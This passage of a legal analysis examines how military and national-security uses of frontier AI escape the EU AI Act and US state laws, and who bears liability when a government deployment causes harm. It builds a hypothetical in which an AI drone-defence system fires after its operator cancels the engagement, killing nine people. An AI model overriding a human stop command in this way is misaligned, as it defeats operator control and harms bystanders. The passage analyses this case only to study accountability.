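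Article 78 also provides a way to check documents that must stay on site, a problem the state laws leave open. When police, border or migration authorities develop certain high-risk systems themselves, the technical documents stay on their premises, and inspectors with the right security clearance read them there. California and New York could use the same method for redacted frameworks if a federal agency cooperated. The EU's version would not cover an intelligence service's own system, because Article 2(3) excludes that system from the Act.

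Incident reports under the Code go to the AI Office and sometimes to national authorities. People can request them from the Commission under the EU's general law on access to documents. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security, defence or military matters, and it can usually withhold reports to protect commercial interests unless an overriding public interest favours release. A journalist who asked about an accident involving an army's model would probably get nothing from the Commission either, but it would have to give reasons for refusing, and the EU's courts could review them.

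## The rules that govern excluded uses instead

An agency whose work falls outside the AI Act or the state laws must still follow other rules. In the United States, these are mostly instructions from the president and the agency's own leaders. In Europe, they are mostly constitutional, human-rights and data-protection law. Nearly all of these rules bind governments, not the companies that supply them.

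How much of the gap these rules fill depends on whether they require a written framework for managing severe risks, an assessment of each system before use, and accident reports, and on whether a body outside the agency can enforce them.

### The national-security memorandum

In October 2024 President Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 and issued an accompanying framework. The framework barred defence and intelligence agencies from certain uses of AI, such as removing people from the steps that carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Before a "high-impact" use, an agency had to assess the risks and test the system. The agency's own chief AI officer could waive these requirements, and no outside body could enforce them.

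On 5 June 2026, President Trump rescinded and replaced the memorandum and its "associated guidance" in section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He did not name the framework, but it is the obvious example of such guidance because Biden's officials wrote it to carry out the memorandum. The policies that individual agencies adopted under the framework may have lasted longer. Under section 3(e), agencies must update their policies after new guidance arrives, which suggests that the old ones remain in force until then.

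Trump gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to write a new policy for AI in national security systems, with "implementation and reporting requirements". A classified annex was due by the same date. The policy should match the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate, so it could restore many of the assessments that the old framework required. No such policy appears to be public.

For now, the memorandum does only part of what the old framework did. Agencies must test and evaluate AI systems, mainly to ensure they are reliable, secure and controllable. Officials also had until early October to draft a joint strategy for managing AI risks and a standard set of testing methods. Trump defined "AI incident response" in the memorandum but never used the term in its operative sections. The definition covers malfunctions, attacks and lost data but does not mention injury to people.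 Section 7(c) prevents anyone from using the memorandum to enforce a right against the government in court.

Commentators disagree about the memorandum's direction. The civil-liberties group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the memorandum and an executive order of 2 June as signs that the administration is becoming more cautious after giving AI companies a relatively free hand. EPIC's view is more convincing on excluded uses, because the specific bans and assessments are gone and nothing public has replaced them. That could change once the new policy appears.

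The memorandum affects developers through their contracts. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the military depends on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer that had agreed to this in a contract could not withdraw the military's copy of a model, even if it had promised in its safety framework to withdraw any model above a certain danger threshold.

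Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year, which they must report to two of the president's assistants. A developer that kept trying to restrict lawful military uses might therefore lose its contracts, as might one whose models proved unreliable, since the policies also cover reliability. If the policies become contract requirements, as the law firm Crowell & Moring expects in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), only the agency could enforce them.

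### The budget office's carve-out

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued two memoranda in April 2025, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. Under M-25-21, an agency must test a high-impact system and assess its likely effects before using it, monitor it afterwards, and give people a way to appeal its decisions.

Both memoranda exclude AI that forms part of a national security system. Federal law defines these systems by function, and they include systems for intelligence work, commanding forces and weapons, as well as classified systems, but not routine administrative ones such as payroll. The result resembles the EU's rule. A Pentagon tool that screens applicants for civilian office jobs would normally fall under M-25-21, while a tool that ranks targets would not.

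Outsiders cannot easily check where the Department of Defense draws this line. Other agencies must submit an inventory of their AI uses, but the department is exempt, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

An agency can go further than the budget office requires. The Department of Homeland Security applies its AI directive to its intelligence staff and its national security systems. The directive requires human oversight of high-impact uses and forbids arrests and searches based solely on an AI system's output. But MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a September revision lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including its bans. The officer must document the reasons and cannot waive laws, regulations or government-wide policy. The budget office's memorandum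 excludes national security systems, so government-wide policy restricts the officer's waivers least for those systems.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets rules for weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. The weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most such weapons before formal development begins and again before the military fields them, and lawyers must check that each weapon is legal. The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior reviews for urgent military need.

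The 2023 version still seems to be in force. Trump ordered an update by 3 September, but no new version appears to be public. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any change within 30 days, so legislators may learn of an update before the public does. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need updating because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

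The directive covers little of what agencies are likely to do with a frontier model. It does not apply to cyber capabilities or to software that isn't part of a weapon system. A model that breaks into an enemy's network by itself would therefore fall outside it, and a model that drafts a target list for an officer to approve may as well. The federal-activity exclusion in the state laws also makes the most difference for cyber operations.

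Older statutes partly make up for this. The Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees of a sensitive military cyber operation within 48 hours, and intelligence agencies must inform the intelligence committees of significant intelligence failures. For electronic surveillance inside the United States, agencies generally need an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The court examines the target and the legal grounds but does not review the software that will analyse the results. None of these rules requires anyone to explain what part an AI model played.

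### "Responsible AI" at the Pentagon

For AI other than autonomous weapons, the Pentagon relies mainly on guidance it calls Responsible AI. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, the department adopted ethical principles in 2020 and six "tenets" in 2021, and in 2022 listed 64 tasks for putting them into practice. The tenets call for oversight, testing and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who led GAO's review, told KJZZ that the tenets are in a memo and not a department instruction (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

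The Pentagon has carried out only part of this guidance. By April 2026 it had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and a council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

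GAO also surveyed officials responsible for ten AI projects, including tools for recognising targets and processing surveillance. Six had identified risks in using their systems in an operational environment. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, which is a basic safeguard. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample of the 378 uses the department had counted by February.

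The Pentagon's priorities have also changed. In a January 2026 strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth interpreted Responsible AI to mean using models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. On this view, a developer's restrictions, which a safety framework may rely on, are an obstacle to responsible use. GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the staffing problem. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October, and GAO cannot compel it to.

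Some newer Pentagon rules do apply to suppliers. Under a software instruction in force since 8 September, companies whose AI services help write the department's software must guarantee by contract that government data will not train outside models, and must let officials audit how the services are used. The people writing the software must also record which models and versions they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Those records could help an investigator trace a fault to a particular model, but the instruction covers only one use of AI.

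### What Congress has required

Congress has mostly used its annual defence authorisation acts to ask for information. The act for fiscal 2025 requires yearly reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. It also states a policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires human action. That policy survived the repeal of Biden's framework because it is in a statute, though the act provides no penalty for departing from it.

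The act for fiscal 2026 goes further in planning for advanced systems. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* sets up a steering committee that must meet at least every three months. Its subjects include technical and operational controls that let people override AI, and how adversaries might use artificial general intelligence. The deputy secretary of defense must report by 31 January 2027. Another section requires the department to develop a common method for assessing the AI models it uses, which would be the closest equivalent to a safety framework for the military as a customer. Neither section lets anyone outside the department stop a deployment.

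### Voluntary commitments by developers

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It is the only one of these American instruments addressed directly to developers. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team checks whether the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator tests the controls again, and a committee of independent board members receives the findings.

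The accord imposes no new regulatory requirements. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The government appoints no auditor and sets no common testing method, so each company can choose its own. Reports of problems go to the company's own board. An auditor could in principle examine a version of a model built for an intelligence agency, but would need the agency's permission to see how the agency used it.

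The White House's 2 June executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, led to a second voluntary arrangement, under which the government reviews frontier models on confidential terms. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump on 9 September to publish the terms, noting that the process gives the government priority access to the models. A review could reveal a dangerous fault before an agency uses a model. But the reviewer and the customer both belong to the federal government, and outsiders cannot tell what happens when a model does badly.

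### European law outside the AI Act

National law, which varies by country, primarily governs European intelligence services and armed forces. France regulates some intelligence algorithms directly. The prime minister may authorise the use of software on telecommunications data to detect signs of a terrorist threat. An independent commission, the CNCTR, gives its opinion first and then has permanent access to the software. The first authorisation lasts two months. To renew it, the service must state how many people or devices the software flagged and how relevant the alerts were. This procedure provides real assessment before use and a real check on errors, but it covers only one intelligence technique and does not extend to an army's choice of targets.

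All 27 EU members are also parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no general exclusion for national security. Under Article 8, a state may interfere with private life to protect national security only if the law provides for the interference and it is necessary in a democratic society. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that bulk interception of communications requires independent authorisation at the start, supervision while it continues and independent review afterwards. Those safeguards apply to the interception as a whole, but it is less clear whether an agency needs a new authorisation when it starts using a far more capable model to analyse messages it already holds.

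The Convention also requires an effective investigation when a state's agents kill someone within its jurisdiction. If soldiers shot the wrong man because a model had confused two names, the investigators would have to examine the model's part in the error. The duty is easiest to apply on the state's own territory. The Court has changed its view of when a state has jurisdiction over fighting abroad, so the family of someone killed there could not count on an investigation. Individuals can bring a case to the Court against a state, usually only after trying the national courts, but they cannot bring one against the developer.

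The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to a company that a state orders to keep or hand over its customers' data, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *La Quadrature du Net*. It excludes an intelligence service's own national-security work, which is outside the scope of EU law. A chatbot company would therefore need a legal basis to give users' conversations to an intelligence service. If the service is foreign, an order from a court or government in its country would not normally be enough without an international agreement.

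The GDPR also covers several of the four questions, but only for personal data. A company must carry out an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people. It generally has 72 hours to tell an independent data-protection authority about a security breach that exposes or destroys personal data. The authority can fine it up to 4% of worldwide turnover for the most serious violations. A model wrongly identifying someone as a terrorist would not be such a breach, so the company would not have to report it on that ground. The company's duties are also less certain if it only processes intercepted messages on the service's behalf, because that work may share the service's exclusion.

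### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, the 46-member human-rights organisation to which the Strasbourg court belongs, opened a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign, but the treaty binds only those that ratify it. Parties must have measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, require testing before first use where appropriate, and set up effective oversight. On paper, these requirements would settle most of the questions that the AI Act leaves open for governments.

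Article 3 of the convention contains three exclusions, for national defence, national security, and research on systems not yet available for use. National defence is excluded completely. A party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human-rights law, and democratic institutions. This condition makes the national-security exclusion slightly narrower than the AI Act's. However, the condition mostly repeats duties that states already have under other treaties, and the convention gives individuals no court in which to enforce it.

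The treaty's explanatory report draws much the same boundary as recital 24 of the AI Act. The treaty still covers dual-use systems to the extent that they serve other purposes, and ordinary police work where national security is not at stake. It therefore leaves the same gap for armies and spy agencies as the AI Act. Parties may choose to apply the treaty to national-security work but are not required to.

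### The laws of war

International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, applies to military AI whether or not any AI law does. It requires armed forces to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and take feasible precautions. It binds the parties to a conflict, meaning states and organised armed groups. A developer does not become a party by selling a model to one, and the law does not require it to test the model, warn the buyer or report an accident. The developer's employees can commit war crimes as individuals, but the ban on taking part in such crimes does not require the developer to manage risk.

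Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. All EU members are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy. Lawyers can dispute whether a general-purpose model that summarises intelligence is a "means or method of warfare". Even when a system clearly is one, the state conducts its own review and need not publish it.

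The protocol also requires commanders to report breaches to the competent authorities. An attack that followed all the rules is not a breach, even if it killed 60 civilians because a model misclassified a shelter as a barracks.

### The answers compared

The table's answers apply to military or national-security uses. A "no" means the instrument does not require the step, although an agency may take it anyway.

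| Instrument | Whom it binds | Written risk framework | Assessment before use | Incident report | Enforcer outside the agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSPM-11, the 2026 memorandum | Agencies; suppliers through contracts | Ordered, but none public | Yes, testing | Left to later policy | No |
| Budget office memoranda | Agencies | No | No | No | No |
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | Yes, for autonomous weapons | Yes, for autonomous weapons | No | No |
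| Responsible AI tenets | The Pentagon, as guidance | Guidance only | Encouraged | No | No |
| Defence authorisation acts | The Pentagon | A common assessment method is due | No | Yearly reports on autonomous weapons | Congress can only ask or legislate |
| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | No | Monitoring and outside checks, for no particular use | To the company's board | No |
| French intelligence law | Agencies and telecoms companies | No | Yes, for one technique | With renewal requests | Yes |
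| European Convention on Human Rights | States | No | For bulk interception | Investigation of some deaths | Yes |
| GDPR | Companies that hold personal data | No | If the risk to people is high | Data breaches only | Yes |
| Council of Europe AI convention | States | No | No | No | No |
| Laws of war | States and armed groups | No | Legal review of new weapons | Breaches, to the authorities | Courts, for war crimes |

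Of these instruments, only the GDPR directly places developers under legal duties that a regulator can enforce, and those duties apply because the developer holds personal data, not because its model is dangerous. French intelligence law requires telecommunications companies to cooperate, but a model developer usually isn't one. Under the American rules, a developer's obligations depend on its contract, and the agency that signed the contract decides whether to enforce them. An agency that wanted its supplier to assess a model for catastrophic risk and report every loss of control could write both duties into the contract without a new law.

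## Who can be held legally accountable when a government deployment causes harm

Only the agency can enforce the safety duties in its contract with a developer, so people outside the contract need another legal route. Suppose a large frontier developer fine-tunes its public model for the US Army, and a defence contractor builds the model into a system that shoots down drones. The Army installs the system at a base in California, where it mistakes a delivery drone for a hostile one. The operator cancels the engagement, but the system fires anyway. Falling debris kills nine people at a bus stop outside the base.

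### What regulators can penalise

The developer must report this loss of control to California, and to New York if the model has a link to that state, even though guarding a base is lawful federal activity. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, each state's attorney general can sue for a penalty only over a missing or deficient document, a forbidden misleading statement, an unreported incident, or a breach of the developer's own framework. If the developer reports on time and has followed its framework, neither state can penalise it under these acts for the nine deaths.

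| | California | New York | EU, for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposes the penalty | A court, if the attorney general sues | A court, if the attorney general sues | The European Commission |
| Maximum | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who can face it | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Any provider of such a model |

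Suppose the developer promised in its framework not to supply a model that failed its stop-command tests, then supplied the Army with a version that had failed them. Suppose it also claimed in its transparency report to have kept the promise, and never reported the deaths. The penalties for these three violations would total at most $3 million in California. In New York they could reach $7 million if the second and third count as "subsequent" violations within a single lawsuit, which the act leaves unclear. The combined $10 million is 2% of the lowest revenue that makes a developer "large".

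Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clauses in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's text apply only to large frontier developers. A defence start-up that trained a frontier model and concealed a fatal accident would face no penalty under either act. California's attorney general could still sue it under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices but caps the ordinary penalty at $2,500 per violation.

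The EU's maximum fine is far higher, at €600 million for a company with €20 billion in annual turnover. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, however, the Commission would have to show that the company broke its duties intentionally or negligently. If the system belonged to a European army, the company could also argue that the Act's duties for AI models do not cover military use, a question the EU's courts have not settled.

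None of these regulators can penalise the Army. Both state acts impose their safety duties only on frontier developers, and intergovernmental immunity would stop a state from enforcing such duties against a federal agency anyway. The regulators cannot penalise the defence contractor either, unless it has trained a frontier model itself.

### Claims against the government

People can sue the United States only where Congress has consented. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows suits over the negligence of government employees, subject to a list of exceptions. The families' first difficulty is that the operator was not negligent, because he cancelled the engagement, so they would have to show negligence by whoever chose, tested or maintained the system.

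One exception covers officials' discretionary decisions, even careless ones. The decisions to buy an autonomous system and to put it near a town probably qualify. But an official has no discretion to skip a step that a binding federal rule requires. If the Army fielded the weapon without a review that its own directive required, the families would have a better claim, but they would also have to prove that the review would have prevented the deaths.

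The 1946 act doesn't make the government liable for a contractor's negligence or allow strict liability, meaning liability without fault. Families who could prove only that the model was defective would therefore have no claim against the Army.

Victims of a similar accident in a combat zone abroad would be worse off. The act excludes claims that arise in a foreign country and claims from the military's "combatant activities" in time of war. The closest precedent for the second exception is the Ninth Circuit's *Koohi v. United States* (1992). In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried a computerised air-defence system called Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter. All 290 people on board died. Relatives of some of the dead sued the United States over the crew's negligence and several companies over the design of Aegis.

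The court dismissed the claims against the United States. Congress had never declared war on Iran, but the judges held that a significant armed conflict was enough for the exception to apply, whether or not the crew had been careless. They based this on the purposes of tort law, the body of law on compensation for wrongful harm. They reasoned that Congress did not want soldiers to worry about lawsuits in battle. They also thought it would make little sense to compensate the few victims of negligence in a war where so many others are harmed deliberately, or to punish service members who were defending themselves.

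The families' remaining option was a claim by their own government. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in May 1989, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States paid $61.8 million for the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability. The nine families in California have no foreign government to sue on their behalf.

Federal law also protects individual officials. If a federal employee causes harm while doing his job, the government normally takes his place as the defendant in a negligence suit. The Army could court-martial an officer who neglected his duty, but the families could not start that process.

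### Claims against the developer and the contractor

The developer and the defence contractor are the more promising defendants. Under ordinary state law, the families could sue them for negligence or for supplying a defective product.

Families could not sue under the RAISE Act, because section 1427 specifies that the act creates no private right of action. SB 53 has no such provision. Only the attorney general can sue for its civil penalty, and it leaves other legal remedies unchanged. Neither act stops families from using a developer's violation of its safety framework as evidence of negligence in an ordinary lawsuit.

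California law may make that evidence especially useful. Under section 669 of the state's Evidence Code, a court presumes negligence if the defendant broke a statute, the breach caused the injury, and the statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury and protect people like the victim. A developer that supplied a model it had committed in its framework to withhold arguably meets all of these conditions. Filing an incident report late would not meet them, because the delay could not have caused deaths that had already happened.

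The defendants would then blame one another. The developer might say that the contractor's software never passed on the cancellation, the contractor might say that the model did not act on it, and both might say that the Army had set the system up wrongly. In New York, section 1427 expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible. Defendants can usually argue this anyway, but a developer might apply the broad word "factor" to the model's own unexpected behaviour. A separate California law, AB 316, has barred that argument since January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it can still dispute causation and point to other people's fault.

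### The government-contractor defence

Companies that work for the military have defences that ordinary suppliers lack. The broadest one for equipment makers comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). A Marine helicopter copilot had survived a crash at sea but drowned, and his father blamed an escape hatch that opened outwards against the water. The Court held that state law cannot make a supplier liable for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions are met:

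- the United States approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The justices wanted to protect the government's choice between designs. They also expected suppliers who faced liability for an official design to refuse to build it or charge the government more.

An AI developer would struggle to meet the first condition, because a model's behaviour comes mostly from training rather than from a drawing that an official can approve. The Army's specification might set the system's accuracy and speed without mentioning the training choices that led it to ignore a cancellation. The Supreme Court gave the example of an officer who orders stock helicopters by model number and gets hatches that happen to open outwards. The government has no significant interest in that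 feature, so state law still applies. An Army unit that licensed the public version of a model would be in much the same position as that officer. The developer would have a stronger argument if Army engineers had helped to train the version they used and had approved its test results.

The developer would also have trouble showing conformity if the specification required the system to stop on command. It might answer that the Army had accepted a small failure rate, and that one failure in many thousands of engagements was within it. If a court agreed, it would be treating the nine deaths as a risk the government had chosen to take.

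A developer's framework could count against it on the question of warnings. Because the developer must assess whether its models circumvent oversight, it may know more than its customer about this kind of failure. It would lose the defence if it withheld a worrying result from the Army, whereas disclosing the result would make a court more likely to treat the accident as the Army's responsibility.

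The defence applies most clearly when the Army itself made the dangerous choice. If the Army's specification had removed the requirement that a person confirm each shot, and the developer had warned against this, the families would probably lose a claim based on the missing step.

### Doing what the government authorised

Another defence, which suits services better than equipment, comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). A contractor had built dikes on the Missouri River for the government, and the work washed away part of a family's land. The contractor was not liable, because the government had validly authorised the work and the contractor had stayed within that authority.

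Lawyers often called this "Yearsley immunity", but the Supreme Court rejected that description on 25 February 2026 in *GEO Group v. Menocal* (reproduced by FindLaw). Detainees had sued the operator of a private immigration detention centre in Colorado over policies that made them clean common areas without pay and offered them $1 a day for other work. The trial judge found that the company had devised these policies itself and that its government contract did not require them. The company wanted to appeal before trial, but all nine justices agreed that it could not, because *Yearsley* gives a contractor a defence to liability, not a right to avoid trial. The federal government had supported the detainees on this point.

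According to Law360's *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Gov't Contractor Litigation* (2026), the ruling ended a long disagreement among the appeals courts. A developer that loses this argument early must now exchange evidence and go to trial before it can appeal, which gives families more leverage in settlement talks. In the drone accident, the defence would probably fail anyway, because the Army had authorised the developer to supply a model that obeyed its operators, and the operator had ordered the model not to fire.

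### Accidents in combat

In *Koohi*, the Ninth Circuit also ruled for the manufacturers of Aegis, holding that companies supplying a warship's weapons owe no duty of care to the people against whom the military directs force. For more than thirty years, contractors could use rulings like this to argue that a combat setting almost completely protected them from liability.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) greatly weakened that argument. Fluor, a military contractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, supervised an Afghan worker who was secretly a Taliban operative. In November 2016 he built a suicide bomb on the base and detonated it, killing five people and wounding 17. Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him, suffered permanent brain injuries and sued Fluor under South Carolina law. The Army had found Fluor primarily responsible because it had not supervised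 the man as its contract required.

The lower courts dismissed the case, holding that state law could not apply to a contractor working within combat operations under military command. On 22 April the Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the government had neither ordered nor authorised what Fluor did, so holding the company liable did not conflict with any military decision. Any federal interest in shielding battlefield decisions would override state law only where a court can reasonably treat the contractor's conduct as the military's own. The ruling lets Hencely's case continue, but he has not yet won damages.

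The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) lists the federal appeals courts for the District of Columbia and the Third Circuit among those whose broader rules the Supreme Court rejected. Neither the report nor the Court's majority opinion mentions *Koohi*. The two decisions are probably compatible. The Vincennes crew meant to destroy the aircraft they fired at, so a suit over the identification software challenged an authorised use of force. If the drone-defence system fired in a combat zone after its operator had cancelled, nobody in the military would have decided to use force, and the developer's conduct would look more like Fluor's.

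The developer could still reasonably reply that the Army knew the system would sometimes misfire and decided to use it anyway, so a jury could not find the system too dangerous without condemning that decision. *Hencely* does not resolve this argument, because the Court assumed that Fluor had acted against its instructions. The families' case might therefore depend heavily on the Army's investigation. If the investigators found that the system had performed as the Army expected, or classified their findings, the families would lack the evidence that helped Hencely most.

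A claim over a simple misidentification in combat would be even harder for the families. If the operator approved a shot because the model had labelled a minibus a missile launcher, the case would closely resemble *Koohi*, even if the model's error was far worse than any human's.

Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicted that defence companies would reconsider their risks and prices. Under Public Law 85-804, a 1958 statute, an agency can also agree to indemnify a contractor against unusually hazardous risks. The families would then have a defendant able to pay, but taxpayers, not the developer, would bear the cost.

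### Evidence that a court may never see

Even a good claim can fail because the government may refuse to produce evidence whose disclosure would harm national security. The Supreme Court confirmed this power in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A bomber carrying secret electronic equipment had crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilians who died asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Court let the Air Force withhold it without showing it to a judge. Decades later the victims' families obtained the declassified report, which described poor maintenance.

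A developer cannot invoke this state-secrets privilege alone because it belongs to the government, but the government can join a lawsuit between private parties to claim it. In *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics* (1991), a federal appeals court dismissed a suit over the death of a sailor on the USS Stark, a frigate that an Iraqi aircraft had hit with missiles. The suit alleged that the makers of the ship's defences had designed and tested them badly, which no court could decide without secret details of how the defences worked. The drone-defence system raises the same difficulty. The families would need the logs of what the model received and did, along with its test results, and the Army might say that disclosing these would show an enemy how to defeat the system.

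A court may also decline to hear a case because the Constitution leaves the matter to Congress or the president, which lawyers call a political question. The majority in *Koohi* held that courts can hear claims for money over a battle, including claims against private defendants, because awarding damages does not require courts to direct military operations. Judge Andrew Kleinfeld agreed that the case should end but would have found, had it been necessary to decide, that the court had no power to hear it. Another appeals court later took a view closer to his in *Carmichael v. Kellogg, Brown & Root* (2009), refusing to hear a claim over a contractor's truck crash in a convoy in Iraq because the military had controlled the route and speed.

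A claim that the developer trained its model badly should survive this objection. But the developer can strengthen the objection by arguing that the Army should never have put the system near a town, because a jury would then have to judge the Army's decision in order to divide the blame.

### The same accident in Europe

If a German army base had operated the system in Germany, the families could sue the German state under its ordinary law on officials' negligence. Their chances would be much lower if the accident happened abroad. In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled, in a case about an air strike near Kunduz in Afghanistan, that this law does not cover combat operations by German forces overseas.

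The AI Act gives injured people no right to damages, and the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw a proposed AI liability directive. A revised product-liability directive may be more useful. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026. Injured people must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that anyone was careless. If a company defies a court order to disclose evidence, the court can presume that the product was defective.

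The directive has no exclusion for military products. A developer might avoid liability if the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements, but an army's contract specification is not obviously a legal requirement. The developer could also argue that the defect lay in the contractor's design and not in the model. On paper, a family in Germany may therefore have a simpler case against the developer than a family in California, even though the AI Act excludes the system.

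### Employees who report a danger

The developer's own staff may be the first to know that the Army's version failed its stop-command tests. SB 53 protects two kinds of disclosure by a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the disclosure is of one of those kinds.

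One ground is a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The federal-activity exclusion applies here too, so an engineer who believed that a lawful military programme was itself too dangerous could not rely on this ground. But on the narrower reading of the exclusion, an engineer who feared that the model might escape its operators and kill hundreds probably could.

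The other is a breach of the developer's duties under the act, where the exclusion matters much less. An employee who disclosed that the developer had failed to report the nine deaths would be protected whether or not the Army's activity was lawful, because a fatal loss of control is reportable in either case. Since the test is reasonable cause, an employee who honestly misread the complicated reporting rules might also be protected.

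SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and responsible colleagues, but not to journalists or campaign groups. Staff outside the safety team, such as an engineer who installed the system at the base, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once he shows that his disclosure contributed to the company's action against him, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Before trial, a judge can order the company to stop retaliating, taking into account how the retaliation might frighten other staff. An appeal does not suspend the order. The company may also have to pay the employee's legal fees.

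Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give each person who reports a concern monthly updates, and share disclosures and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. If a concern involves a classified network, directors without clearances could receive only an unclassified version.

SB 53 does not authorise employees to disclose classified information, so the Pentagon's inspector general is a safer recipient for classified test results than California's attorney general. Federal law separately protects many defence contractors' employees who report to the inspector general, but they could still lose their clearances. SB 53 would not prevent this, because it binds only developers and the agency grants and withdraws clearances. The developer could then dismiss an employee whose job required a clearance and argue that it had a legitimate, independent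 reason.

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects employees who tell a supervisor or public body about an employer's practice that they reasonably believe is unlawful or a substantial and specific danger to the public. Section 740 doesn't use the definition of catastrophic risk, so that definition's federal exclusion doesn't apply, but it also doesn't require an anonymous reporting channel. In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, though the directive leaves rules on classified information in place.

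### Who should hold military users to account

Justice Samuel Alito argued for leaving accountability to federal authorities in his dissent in *Hencely*, which Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined. The Constitution gives the power to wage war to Congress and the president and largely forbids it to the states, so he concluded that no state law, including negligence law, may intrude on combat operations. He predicted that at trial Fluor would probably challenge the Army's decision to give a former Taliban member access to the base, and might demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders. A jury might then end up judging military strategy. Judge Kleinfeld had made a similar argument in *Koohi*, citing Alexander Hamilton's view that the direction of war calls for a single hand.

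Thomas answered with a case from an undeclared naval war with France. An American captain had seized a Danish ship on the navy secretary's orders, and in 1804 the Supreme Court made him pay damages because the orders exceeded what Congress had authorised. Thomas saw no reason to protect a contractor that had disobeyed orders when officers who followed them could be liable. Alito objected that such early cases applied federal judge-made law, not state law. Thomas replied that this made no difference, because a constitutional bar on war-related claims would have defeated those claims too. He also cited a 2008 Pentagon warning that contractors should not expect to avoid accountability for their own actions by invoking the government's defences.

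John Muckelbauer, general counsel of the Veterans of Foreign Wars, filed briefs supporting Hencely, and the VFW quotes his view that contractors "cannot evade accountability when their actions fall outside authorized military direction". The civil-liberties groups EPIC and ECNL worry more about government agencies. They argue that loose rules and broad exclusions leave governments free to use AI against people's rights with too little outside control.

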